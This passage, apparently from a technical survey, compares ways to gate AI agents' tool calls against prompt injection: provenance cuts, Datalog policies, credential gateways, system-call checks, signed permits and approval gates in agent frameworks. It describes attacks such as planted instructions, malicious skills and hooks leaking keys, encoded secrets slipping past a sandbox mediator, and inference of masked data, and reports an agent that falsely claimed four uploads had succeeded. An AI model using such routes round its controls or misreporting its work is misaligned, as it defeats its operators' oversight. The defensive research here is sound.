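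Later work moved from single programs to networks of machines. Erbacher and colleagues describe the placement of security checks on distributed hosts as a "poset cut", where "poset" is short for partially ordered set. Each possible point of attack and each valuable component gets an integrity level ℓ. The task is to find the smallest set of arrows to guard such that, if an unguarded path from *x* to *y* remains, then

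ℓ(*x*) ≥ ℓ(*y*).

In other words, low-integrity information can't reach a high-integrity component without a check. Some levels may be unordered, such as those of two departments that don't trust each other. Erbacher and colleagues prove that any multicut problem can be rewritten as a poset cut, so the general version is no easier than multicut. The problem is still NP-hard for a single chain of three levels, but for chains they give an exact method that takes time proportional to 4<sup>*p*</sup>*pn*<sup>4</sup>, where *p* is the number of arrows in the cut. The exponential part depends on *p* and not on the size of the network, which helps if a few guards are enough.

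### A cut for every tool call

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies minimum cuts to agents while they run. Zhan and colleagues also compute a cut, but during an incident. PACE pauses each tool call just before it executes and adds it to a provenance graph that records which data went into which earlier calls. The sources are outside data, such as web pages and tool results, and secrets, such as passwords. The sink is the call's effect, if the rules class it as unsafe. Nobody can undo an earlier call, so PACE gives the arrows from earlier calls unlimited capacity and can cut only the arrows of the current call.

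This leaves just two options. Every dangerous path ends by going from a piece of data into the call and from the call to its effect. A cut therefore has to contain either the final arrow *e*<sub>T</sub>, which means blocking the call, or every argument arrow that the sources can reach, a set called *A*\*. The cheapest cut costs

min{κ(*e*<sub>T</sub>), κ(*A*\*)},

where κ is the cost of cutting. If *A*\* is empty, the call needs no cut.

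Suppose the agent wants to send an email whose recipient comes from the user's request and whose text comes from a web page. The system can block the email or blank out the text. Blanking counts as a cut only if the replacement reveals nothing about the original, not even its length, and the agent would have sent the email whatever the page contained. When a model chose to make the call, usually nobody can guarantee the second condition. Li and colleagues conclude that the cut that protects against untrusted text is "almost always" the final arrow, so in practice it is best to gate the final call.

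That conclusion rests on an argument about the design, and they did not measure how often it holds. The closest evidence comes from AgentDyn, one of their eight benchmarks. PACE checked 6,647 calls there and proposed a cut for 5,842 of them, but never carried out a rewrite that would have let a call continue with altered arguments.

PACE also has a separate check that compares what each call would do with what the user's request authorises. The researchers switched PACE's parts on and off across 1,167 test cases, using one model, Qwen-3.8-27B.

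| Protection | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Cut only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| All of PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The cut alone stops these attacks, but it also stops most of the agent's work. If an agent reads the web, outside text could have influenced most of its calls. A path in the graph shows only that possible influence, not whether the user wanted the call. The graph is therefore good for finding where calls need a decision, but the authority check is much better for deciding whether to allow them.

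Li and colleagues tested a version in which the authority check can release calls that the cut would block, but released calls lose the cut's guarantee. A stricter version keeps the guarantee, but they did not test it. Across the eight benchmarks and three models, the tested version had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, though the table shows a much larger loss on the AgentDyn cases. In a small test with attacks that adapted to the defence, none of 30 succeeded, compared with 21 of 30 against an unprotected agent. With so few cases, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%.

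Li and colleagues also explain why a review before installation can't replace this last gate. An add-on for sending mail might consist of a little code and some written instructions for the model. The honest version's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, while the malicious version's tell it to copy a password into the message. The code is identical, so a review that looks only at the code must treat both versions alike. If it lets the honest one run without a gate at run time, it lets the malicious one do so too. This argument doesn't apply to a review that can tell the two sets of instructions apart, but such a review has to judge text that the attacker wrote.

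### If the drawing lacks an arrow

The main objection to all of these methods is that a cut guards only the routes that appear in its graph. PACE has this problem even though it builds its graph automatically. Li and colleagues list four kinds of influence that its graph misses: reads that a tool doesn't declare, outside calls that a tool makes internally, text that the model paraphrases, and file changes made through routes that PACE doesn't track.

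Cuts differ in how many missing arrows they can tolerate. The office with the mailbox and the coding agent's credential has five smallest cuts, each with two gates. The drawing could be missing up to 20 arrows among the office's six inner components, four from those components into E, and ten from the two sources into those components. For each cut, the table shows how many of these 34 arrows would open a bypass if that arrow were the only one missing.

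| Gates | Between inner components (20) | Into E (4) | From W or M (10) | Total (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| R, K | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| O, C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| R, O | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| O, D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Gates at T and C, right next to the sink, work however the inner routes change. The agents can share a new folder, hand tasks to one another in a new way or start reading each other's notes, and every email will still pass through a gate. Gates at R and K, next to the sources, also work however the inner routes change, but they require a complete list of the places where outside text comes in. That list is long in an agent system and grows with every new tool that returns text. The list of ways to send an email is shorter, and the office can control it because each way needs a working credential.

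Even the list of credentials can be incomplete. Taipale and Lainio (2026) point out in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* that several services in supposedly separate domains may accept tokens from one issuer, so an attacker who compromises the issuer can get past the boundaries between them. If the email service accepts such tokens, anything that can issue one has an arrow into E, even without the email password.

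A gate at the sink also loses some of its advantage if it uses the inner graph to decide which calls to check. When a model paraphrases a web page in an email, PACE's graph may have no path from the page to the email, so the cut is empty. The authority check doesn't need that path because it compares the email with what the user asked for.

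## Should the gate sit in the agent framework, at a gateway or in the operating system?

The main gate should sit at a gateway that alone holds the credential for the protected service. It needs a sandbox underneath that leaves the agents no other way out, and records from the agent framework that show what prompted each call. No single level is enough, because a gate in the framework can use the task and history behind a call, but a program can bypass it. A gate in the operating system is much harder to bypass, but it has to check file names and network connections with little information about their purpose.

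In the office assistant's drawing, two arrows take an email from the coding agent through the tool proxy to the email service. The arrows stand for several layers of software that the drawing doesn't show, and each layer could hold a gate.

### One email, level by level

Suppose the coding agent is about to email an invoice.

1. The model writes text that names the email tool and gives the recipient and the message.
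2. The agent framework reads that text and calls the matching function through a wrapper.
3. The function sends a request to the tool gateway.
4. The tool process, which is the program that does the work, builds the message.
5. That program asks the operating system to open a connection. A request like this from a program to the operating system is a system call.
6. The message leaves the office's network through an exit such as a proxy or firewall.
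7. The email service checks the credential and sends the email.

| Level | What a gate there can use | What it can stop | What bypasses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The conversation and the proposed call | A call before the framework acts on it | Whatever a permitted script or tool does later |
| Framework wrapper | The call and the recorded history of every agent | Any call made through the wrapper | Code that opens its own connection |
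| Tool gateway | The request, the caller's identity and the full response | The request, or parts of the response | Another working credential or route |
| Tool process | The tool's own next step | That tool's actions | A malicious tool, or a different tool |
| System call | The actual file, program or address | One file write, program start or connection | Harm inside a permitted connection |
| Network exit | The destination and, after decryption, the content | Traffic that leaves the network | Local damage, or another exit |
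| Receiving service | The request and its credential | The final effect | A valid request made for a bad reason |

Some actions don't pass through all three levels. For example, a shell command that deletes a local file goes from the framework to a process and then to the operating system without passing through a gateway.

If an agent writes to a protected file under another name, a check on the call's arguments misses the write because the names don't match, but the operating system resolves the alias to the real file. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested such writes with a coding agent. A check on the proposed call let the agent change the protected file, while a sandbox that made the file read-only stopped it. For outgoing requests, the check on the call has the advantage because it has the whole message, while the sandbox has only the destination address.

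A warning in the model's context can't replace a gate at any of these levels. Maloyan and Namiot tested their health-check attack with OpenClaw's own security warning around the stored note in the model's context. In 19 of 20 trials, the model still created the scheduled job that would contact the attacker. The test covered only one unnamed model and one scenario, so it can't establish a general rate.

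### In the framework: rules about where a call came from

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) puts the gate at the point where the framework turns a model's text into a function call. Its system, FORGE, wraps the tool functions of several agent frameworks, along with two common Python libraries for web requests. The wrappers record every message, tool call and result in a provenance graph. FORGE pauses each action before it runs and applies a policy to the graph.

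The policies are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. One rule blocks an outside email that carries a secret and that untrusted input has influenced:

Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*)

Two more rules define "tainted":

Tainted(*e*) if UntrustedInput(*e*)

Tainted(*e*) if DependsOn(*e*, *e*′) and Tainted(*e*′)

The last rule refers to itself, so the label follows a chain of any length. If the wrappers record both the research agent's write to the shared store and the coding agent's read, an email sent along the route W-R-D-C-T-E carries the label even though four components separate it from the web page. Similar rules carry the "secret" label. A denial overrides any permission, and the team's default applies when no rule does. FORGE also waits to decide until the graph contains everything that led to the action, so it won't mistake a tainted call for a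 clean one because a record arrived late.

Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies in FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with hostile instructions planted in tool results. Every set-up in the table used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Protection | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack |
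|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Plus a filter that lets a model pick the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Plus FORGE, strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Plus FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The strict policy blocks any consequential call once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The provenance policy also checks whether the user asked for the effect and where the recipient or target came from. Both ran at the same level of the stack, but the provenance policy completed almost twice as many tasks, so the choice of policy matters at least as much as the choice of level. The simple filter was also competitive, completing 11 percentage points more tasks than the provenance policy while letting through about two more attacks per hundred.

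A refusal can also help an agent. FORGE returns the reason for a refusal, so an agent that tries to cancel a ticket against the airline's rules can change course. In simulated airline customer service, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE, though one of the three did slightly worse. The check typically took less than a millisecond.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through a wrapper and the graph records everything the policy needs. Code that opens a raw network connection breaks the first condition. So would a script that a permitted shell tool starts in a separate process, unless that process is instrumented too. A function that starts several tasks at once can break the second condition, because FORGE may judge a call before recording what those tasks did. The agent's final answer to the user isn't a tool call, and FORGE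 did not check it in the AgentDojo tests. Once Palumbo and colleagues excluded attacks whose calls FORGE had fully blocked, the remaining successes, about 0.2% of attacks, were all in that final text.

### Five hooks that record and five that decide

Maloyan and Namiot divide the same work between two kinds of hook, a hook being a point where the runtime calls the security software. Five hooks record where information came from:

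- H1 labels each incoming message with its channel, sender and device.
- H2 copies the labels of everything that influenced a memory into that memory when the assistant writes it.
- H3 notes which memories the assistant has recalled, so that their labels count towards its next action.
- H4 labels a new or changed skill, which is a set of reusable instructions or code.
- H5 registers a skill's contents when the assistant loads it.

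The other five hooks control whether an action may go ahead. H6 covers tool calls, H7 shell commands, H8 lasting file changes, H9 scheduled jobs, and H10 messages and network traffic. Approval to load a skill doesn't cover what the skill does later, since each of its effects has to pass H7 to H10 as a new action.

The deciding hooks all apply one test. Let Π<sub>α</sub> be the set of sources that influenced action α, and 𝒯 the set of sources that the owner trusts. The action may proceed only if

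Π<sub>α</sub> ⊆ 𝒯, or the owner has approved exactly α.

Each approval is tied to one specific action by a fingerprint computed from the kind of action, its inputs, arguments and target, and the device it will run on. The approval expires, works only once, and arrives through a channel that the model can't write to. An attacker therefore can't reuse an old approval or change the recipient after the owner has agreed. A framework that stores "the user approved email" for a whole session lacks this protection.

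The design counts everything in the session's context as an influence, so after the assistant reads one email from a stranger, almost every later action needs approval. An owner who gets that many requests may soon approve them by habit.

The hooks also cover only software that calls them. A skill that makes its own system calls never triggers a hook, so Maloyan and Namiot regard an enclosing sandbox as mandatory. For the scheduled-job attack, they built three hooks that record and two that decide (H1, H2, H3, H6 and H9 in total). In their tests, these hooks blocked the attacker's job and allowed one that came only from the owner. The tests confirm the logic on a simulated part of OpenClaw but don't measure how well the full design would resist attackers.

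### At a gateway that holds the credential

The gateway is usually the lowest level at which a request can still be recognized as a business action. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) proposes "out-of-band policy enforcement", in which the check runs outside the agent's reasoning and the agent can't change it. The gateway keeps the credential for the service behind it, and the surrounding platform identifies the calling agent, so the agent can't give a false name in its request.

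A connector translates each request into terms that a policy can use, such as "update this issue" or "return these customer records". The gateway then works in this order:

1. It refuses the call, holds it for an outside decision, or permits it. Holding one call doesn't stop other agents from acting in the meantime.
2. It narrows a permitted request, for example by adding a condition to a search or limiting the number of records.
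3. It sends the request with its own credential.
4. It removes records and fields that the agent may not have, and masks sensitive text in what remains.
5. It passes the result to the agent.

Step 4 keeps secrets and hostile instructions out of the model's context, which a gate on outgoing actions can't do.

Two people can write the rules. The owner of the data sets the maximum that any agent may do, and whoever builds an agent can restrict that agent further. Write *C* for the set of exchanges that the credential permits, *S* for those that the owner's policy permits, and *S*<sub>A</sub> for those still permitted after the agent's own restrictions. Then

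*S*<sub>A</sub> ⊆ *S*, and every exchange that takes place is in *C* ∩ *S*<sub>A</sub>.

The first part holds because an agent's rules can only add restrictions, and adding a restriction can't expand what the agent can access. A careless agent builder can therefore make an agent less useful, but can't give it access that the data's owner withheld. The result assumes that the gateway identifies each caller correctly and handles every call.

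Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two widely used systems for tracking work. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change reached the service. Agents with six written data-handling rules in their prompts failed in 57.6% of trials, and the same agents behind the gateway failed in 0.2%. When each group of related tasks was weighted equally, the reduction was 41 percentage points.

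The share of tasks completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Much of that loss was intended, since some tasks asked for things the policy forbids. The share completed safely, as graded by a language model, rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. Only 5 of the 71 tasks were supposed to pass through the gateway unchanged, so these figures don't show how much ordinary work it would obstruct.

The other set-ups show why it matters how early a check acts. The six written rules cut the share of answers that revealed an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but they barely changed how often protected data entered the context (52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules). A second model that reviewed each answer did no better on the combined measure, with a failure rate of 58.6% in the tests on one model, because it acted after the data had entered the context and the changes had been made.

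Agents could still infer hidden information from what the gateway allowed. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, the gateway masked the addresses in the results but let the agent search on them. The agent then read the number of matches, which was two for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh".

Field-level filtering also needs a description of each tool's output, which most tools lack. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, of which only 234 declared an output format. Their test avoided this problem because they wrote the connectors themselves. They work for Redpanda, which has a production version of the system. Nobody has yet repeated the results on live services.

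### At the system call

A tool can behave quite differently from its description. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool named `validate_patch`, which checks a proposed code change as advertised and then deletes a system file that holds password data. The model's text, the function call and the tool's reply all look normal. One defence that judged tool calls avoided the damage only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the malicious tool.

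AgentBouncer uses a Linux kernel feature to pause system calls that involve files, programs, processes or the network. It checks each call against earlier decisions in the same run, then a list of 60 routine permissions, and then any permission that covers the whole folder. If none applies, it sends the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason and the system call to a language model, which judges whether the action is necessary and whether it is safe. The model should refuse anything unsafe and require more confidence in an action's safety when the action seems less necessary.

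This makes some information about an action's purpose available at a lower level, where there is normally none. For example, adding a line to a shell's start-up file makes sense if the user asked to change the search path for programs, but it is suspicious if the user asked to update a README file.

At the system-call level, installing a package and sending a password to an attacker can both look like a connection to some address on port 443. AgentBouncer therefore forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the model receives the full URL and the content. For other connections, the model receives only the destination and port.

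Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks on a coding agent, combining 85 harmful goals with four attack methods. The attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time without protection and 10.6% of the time with AgentBouncer. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.9% of its programming tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it. The checks added an average of 47 seconds and about a third of a US cent per task.

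Another system, AgentSentinel, also follows low-level events, but it is a monitor that checks them after they happen and then kills the program responsible. In the `validate_patch` case it correctly recognised the deletion, but the file was already gone, and saving it would have required a gate that checked the action before it ran.

Of the 340 attacks, 36 (10.6%) still worked, so a gate that is hard to avoid can still be fooled. In some of the tests, the attacker's instruction was part of the task description, which AgentBouncer's model also reads, so the text that misled the agent may have misled the model too. The stored decisions are also a risk, because permission for a whole folder covers files that nobody has examined. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the results of earlier checks applies here too.

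A gate at this level is also poorly suited to judging business actions, because sending a true invoice and sending a false one produce the same sequence of system calls. They differ in the text of the message and in who asked for it, so AgentBouncer needs the decrypting proxy and the task description.

### When one layer opens a way round another

It seems natural to combine a check that understands the request with a sandbox that is hard to escape. Singh and Srinivasa found that the combination can let through attacks that the sandbox alone would have stopped. Their coding agent sometimes had to upload a status report to an approved service, while hidden instructions told it to include a secret. They compared five set-ups:

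| Set-up | Harmful runs, pilot | Harmless tasks completed, pilot | Harmful runs, larger test | Harmless tasks completed, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Check on the proposed call | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without network access | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Check, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
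| The same, plus a search for known secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented every leak but also blocked every legitimate upload. To restore the uploads, the fourth set-up adds a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends requests the check has approved. The check looked only at the destination, and as Singh and Srinivasa put it, "destination authorization is not payload authorization". If the agent addressed a request containing a secret to the approved service, the check approved it and the mediator delivered it.

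On a component graph, the mediator adds a route from the agent to the service, so the sandbox no longer blocks every route between them. The mediator therefore needs a gate that is at least as strict about content as the sandbox was about connections.

A search for known secrets looked for complete lines from the secrets file, so in the larger test it missed a secret value that the agent sent without the label that came before it on the line. In a separate test, the search also missed a secret that the agent sent in encoded form.

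The sandboxed set-ups also included some checks in the harness, the program that runs the agent, so the sandbox may not have caused every refusal in the table. A follow-up test removed those checks and used two existing products, the scanner SafeAgents and the sandbox OpenShell, with the same pattern of results. With the sandbox alone, none of 12 attacks caused harm and 2 of 4 harmless tasks succeeded. With both products and a mediator, all 4 harmless tasks succeeded, but 2 of the 7 attacks with usable results leaked an entire file of secrets in encoded form.

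Singh and Srinivasa then tried a gate that permitted only a short list of exact messages. It blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. Another version accepted several notations but still required the approved content. It allowed both uploads and blocked both attacks. This works when there is only one acceptable message. The office can't list every acceptable email, but it could keep a list of the bank details that may appear on an invoice.

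Each of the four times the stricter gate refused the upload, the agent reported that it had published the message. A team that counted successes from the agent's reports would have recorded four uploads that never happened. All these tests used one small local model and a few tasks written for them, so the counts don't predict how often such leaks occur elsewhere. The tests do show that adding a component to a secure system can make it less secure.

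### Is one gateway enough?

People who favour a central gateway argue that only the gateway should hold the credentials, so that an agent that follows a hostile instruction can't use them to reach the service directly. The team also has one place to write rules, one log to read and one component to protect.

The objection to checking permissions only at the gateway is that every service behind it then accepts whatever the gateway sends. A forgotten credential or an open internal connection lets a request bypass the gateway and reach a service that makes no checks of its own. An attacker who takes over the gateway also gets all of its credentials. If every request arrives under the gateway's name, a service can't apply different rules to the research agent and the coding agent. The remedy is for each service to check requests too.

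Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes one way to do this and argues that a gateway can't replace it. A central component still decides, but the program that carries out the action refuses to act without a signed permit. The steps are:

1. The central component rewrites the proposed action in a standard form, so that two requests that differ only in the order of their fields become identical.
2. It computes a fingerprint *h* of that form.
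3. It applies the policy and, if the action may proceed, signs a permit that contains *h*, the version of the policy and a summary of the system's current state.
4. The receiving program checks the signature, recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with *h*.

Calling the receiving program directly fails because the caller has no permit. A permit for one email can't be used for another because the two emails have different fingerprints.

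In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 direct calls succeeded, and neither did any of 10,000 attempts to use an old permit for a new action. But Fatmi also reports a coverage score of 0.9987, defined as one minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit. Taken literally, that score means about 13 in 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to test requests that were never going to receive permits, which doesn't explain why they would count as having run. The tests used receiving programs built for the purpose on a single computer, and Fatmi works for the company that develops Faramesh. The mechanism is sound in principle, but these results add little evidence for it.

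The gaps in each arrangement depend on who runs the service. The office can change its own shared store and calendar to require a permit, but it can't change an outside email provider, which will accept any request with a working password. The password then acts as the permit, so the provider's check is only as reliable as the office's control over who has the password. The two sides therefore disagree less about outside services than about internal ones, where a check at each service would catch a component that bypasses the gateway.

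Neither a gateway nor a permit system helps if the central decision is wrong. A gateway that accepts a false invoice as real will send the email, and a permit system that makes the same mistake will sign it. Verifying the signature confirms that the email was approved, but not that it should have been. Further layers help only if they use different information, such as the accounts department's list of known bank details.

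### Getting the purpose down to the gate

A lower-level gate can use the purpose of a call only if something above it passes that purpose down. The three working systems give the gate different information. FORGE attaches the identifier of the message that started the action, and the gate looks up the history in its own graph. Millstone and colleagues' gateway receives the agent's identity from the platform, but not the chain of messages behind the request. AgentBouncer receives the agent's own explanation of what it is doing.

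The explanation is the most informative of these and also the easiest to corrupt. An agent that has accepted a hostile instruction will probably describe the result as a normal part of its task. An identifier is much harder to misuse if the framework attaches it and the agent can't replace it.

For the office assistant, each email request to the tool proxy should therefore include the name of the calling agent and an identifier for the message that prompted the request. The framework has to supply both outside the arguments that the model writes. The proxy can then trace an invoice back through the shared store to a web page. The coding agent's sandbox should allow connections only to the model, the store, the orchestrator and the proxy, so that a script can't reach the email service even if someone has left a password in a file.

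## Does pausing at a gate stop everything it should?

Pausing at a gate often fails to stop everything it should, because agent frameworks run branches in parallel and may repeat a step after a pause. Suppose the office requires the owner's approval before it issues an invoice. The orchestrator starts two branches at once: one asks the owner to approve the invoice, and the other has the coding agent email the customer that payment is due. The owner rejects the invoice two minutes later, but the customer already has the email. The pause stopped only the approval branch, so the other branch could send the email without bypassing the tool proxy.

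### What a pause should guarantee

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out what operators expect from the controls that stop an agent. This "barrier contract" has four clauses:

- **Approval:** while a run waits for a decision, none of its gated effects executes.
- **Rejection:** a rejected effect never executes.
- **Resume:** each effect executes at most once, even if the framework repeats a step.
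- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller learns that the run has stopped, no further effect of that run takes place.

An effect executes when the tool can no longer undo it on its own, such as when it hands an email over for delivery. The contract doesn't require anyone to decide quickly, or at all.

No framework formally guarantees this contract. Khan infers it from the names of the controls, from developer guides, and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes pausing "graph execution" rather than one branch. A framework's developers could reply that a programmer who wants two actions to wait should put an approval in front of both. The software does work that way, but an operator who clicks "reject" will still expect that nothing has happened.

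### Six frameworks, tested without a model

Khan tested each clause with the smallest workflow that could break it. The workflows used fixed steps instead of a language model, so each test ran the same way every time. Every effect added a line to a log, which showed whether the effect happened before or after the decision. Khan defined what would count as a failure before running each test.

| Framework | Sibling action runs during the pause | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after timeout |
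|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | Not tested | Yes | Caller has to wait until it lands |

While an action waited for approval, its siblings (actions on parallel branches of the same step) still ran in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. These five count as four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph. CrewAI is not one of the five because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

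Khan then generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows with one approval step each. LangGraph runs steps in rounds, and each round includes every step that is ready. All 577 effects in the same round as the approval executed during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval. A LangGraph team can therefore avoid this failure by making every consequential action depend on the approval, although those actions then have to wait for it. Answering the approval request faster doesn't help, because the other steps in the round finish before LangGraph returns control to the program that could deliver an answer.

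Actions repeat because LangGraph restarts a paused step from its beginning, according to documentation from LangChain, the company behind it. If the coding agent emails a customer and then asks for approval of a discount in the same step, the customer gets a second email when the owner approves. The usual remedy is to move the email to an earlier step, which LangGraph doesn't rerun. In a forum post, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complained that splitting steps this way "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime".

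Whether cancellation works depends on how the tool is written. In the Python frameworks, the failures came from tools running on a separate thread, which kept going after the cancellation. Ordinary asynchronous code stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried it. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code kept running and acted, because JavaScript can't interrupt a promise, its standard way of representing pending work.

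Timeout behavior varied more across frameworks. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the calling program, and the action took effect after that program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow its time limit to be set on a synchronous tool, so a framework can avoid the problem by not offering a time limit it can't enforce.

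Khan also tested Temporal, a workflow engine that records each completed action and reuses the result after a restart. This prevented actions from running twice, but a sibling still acted while the workflow waited for approval. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that it would prevent this.

### How often models trigger the sibling failure

The framework tests show what can happen but not how often it happens. Khan wrote ten tasks and counted how often a model requested a consequential action in the same turn as a harmless lookup. He then ran four models in LangGraph on the three tasks most likely to produce this combination.

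| Model | Requested both in one turn (ten tasks) | Action ran during the pause (three tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 runs |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 runs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 of 300 runs |

The rates depend on the task and on the service that delivers the model. Llama reached 90% on one task but almost never produced the combination through a shared routing service. Khan found that Llama didn't group harmless lookups through that service either, so he retested it through another provider.

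The action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 live runs, which was every run where a model requested the combination. The test's design almost guaranteed this, because Khan's workflow always put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on its sibling. If an office attached the approval to the email call itself, a lookup beside it could run during the pause without doing damage. The danger arises when a turn contains two consequential actions and only one has to wait.

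Ordinary work produced few such turns. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark written by other researchers, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. Of these, 71 included a consequential action, and none of those also included a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information first, then acted one step at a time. Claude never made two changes in one turn, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action.

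Some tasks make the combination much more likely. When Khan asked GPT-4o to do two independent things, such as deploy a program and notify the team, the model requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

An attacker can also encourage an agent to request a refund alongside lookups. When Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o requested both together in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. The refund went through during the pause in all 121 cases. Khan tested only one ticket, so the differences between models may not hold for other attacks.

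Public bug reports support part of the case. Khan found 13 reports of related failures, including repeated steps and cancelled work that kept running. None described a sibling's action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve a paused action, though an operator might not notice if this happened.

### A gate outside the framework

If branches run in parallel and an approval pauses only its own branch, the framework must either make all other consequential actions wait, let some of them take effect during the pause, or leave a separate component to decide when each action may proceed. Khan chose a separate component, SoundGate, and built it outside the framework so that one gate can serve several frameworks. Every tool must get permission from this small program before it acts.

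Each request names the run, gives the action a key, and states whether the action needs approval. SoundGate checks the request in this order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released an action with the same key in that run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If somebody has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
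5. Otherwise, it releases the action and records the key.

The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats a step. A key such as "invoice 1047, first email" would work, but a new random number for each attempt would let the duplicate through. If two different emails share a key, SoundGate blocks the second.

Under these rules, SoundGate releases any action not marked as needing approval, even while the owner is deciding about another one. The office therefore has to mark both the invoice and the payment email for approval. Sibling branches can still read and calculate during the pause.

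With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an effect during the pause. SoundGate also blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. In 20 τ-bench episodes, it released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change and a maximum of 3.3. The test approved each change immediately, so those times exclude the wait for a person. Saving each decision to disk before replying raises the median delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, but preserves the gate's decisions after a crash.

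All of this depends on complete mediation, which means that every tool call must go through the gate. The wrapper that asks SoundGate for permission takes about 22 lines of Python, but any tool without it can act without permission. Khan's remedy is a sandbox that lets tools connect only to the gate, so an unwrapped tool fails with an error instead of sending an email unnoticed. Tools that act through files or shared memory need further restrictions.

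The gate also has to be correct. Using more rigorous checks, Khan found two bugs that ordinary tests had missed, including one that could release the same held action twice. He fixed both and proved the four properties for a model of the gate's logic. Tests comparing that model with the running program found no differences, though this is weaker evidence than a proof about the program itself.

### Deciding at proposal or at commit

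SoundGate can hold an action until somebody decides, but the evidence needed to decide well may not exist yet. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that follows a setup guide from the web. The guide includes a step to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so refusing such hooks would block ordinary work. But when this hook runs, it tries to send the user's private key to an attacker.

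KAIROS writes the hook to a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its code, the hook runs inside an isolated virtual machine and tries to send the key. KAIROS blocks the request and, because of this attempt, discards the hook before it reaches the real project. KAIROS decides at commit, when an effect is about to become permanent, instead of at proposal, when the agent first attempts it.

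For each effect *e*, KAIROS uses the history σ of everything that has crossed the virtual machine's boundary:

δ(σ, *e*) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}.

The gate refuses an effect if a written rule forbids it. It releases an effect if the recipient, address or command comes from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers every other effect to a person or a second language model, which decides whether to release it but can't override a rule.

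The third option lets a monitor enforce more kinds of rule. Suppose the office accepts an invoice email followed by an entry in its accounts, but not an email without an entry. A gate that must allow or refuse each action at once can't enforce this rule, because the email comes before the entry. If it refuses the email, it blocks a valid sequence, and if it allows the email, the agent may stop before making the entry. A monitor with the third option can hold the email until the agent attempts the entry, then release both. Ferrando's proof doesn't cover this rule, because the proof assumes that every opening part of a safe sequence is also safe, and the email alone isn't.

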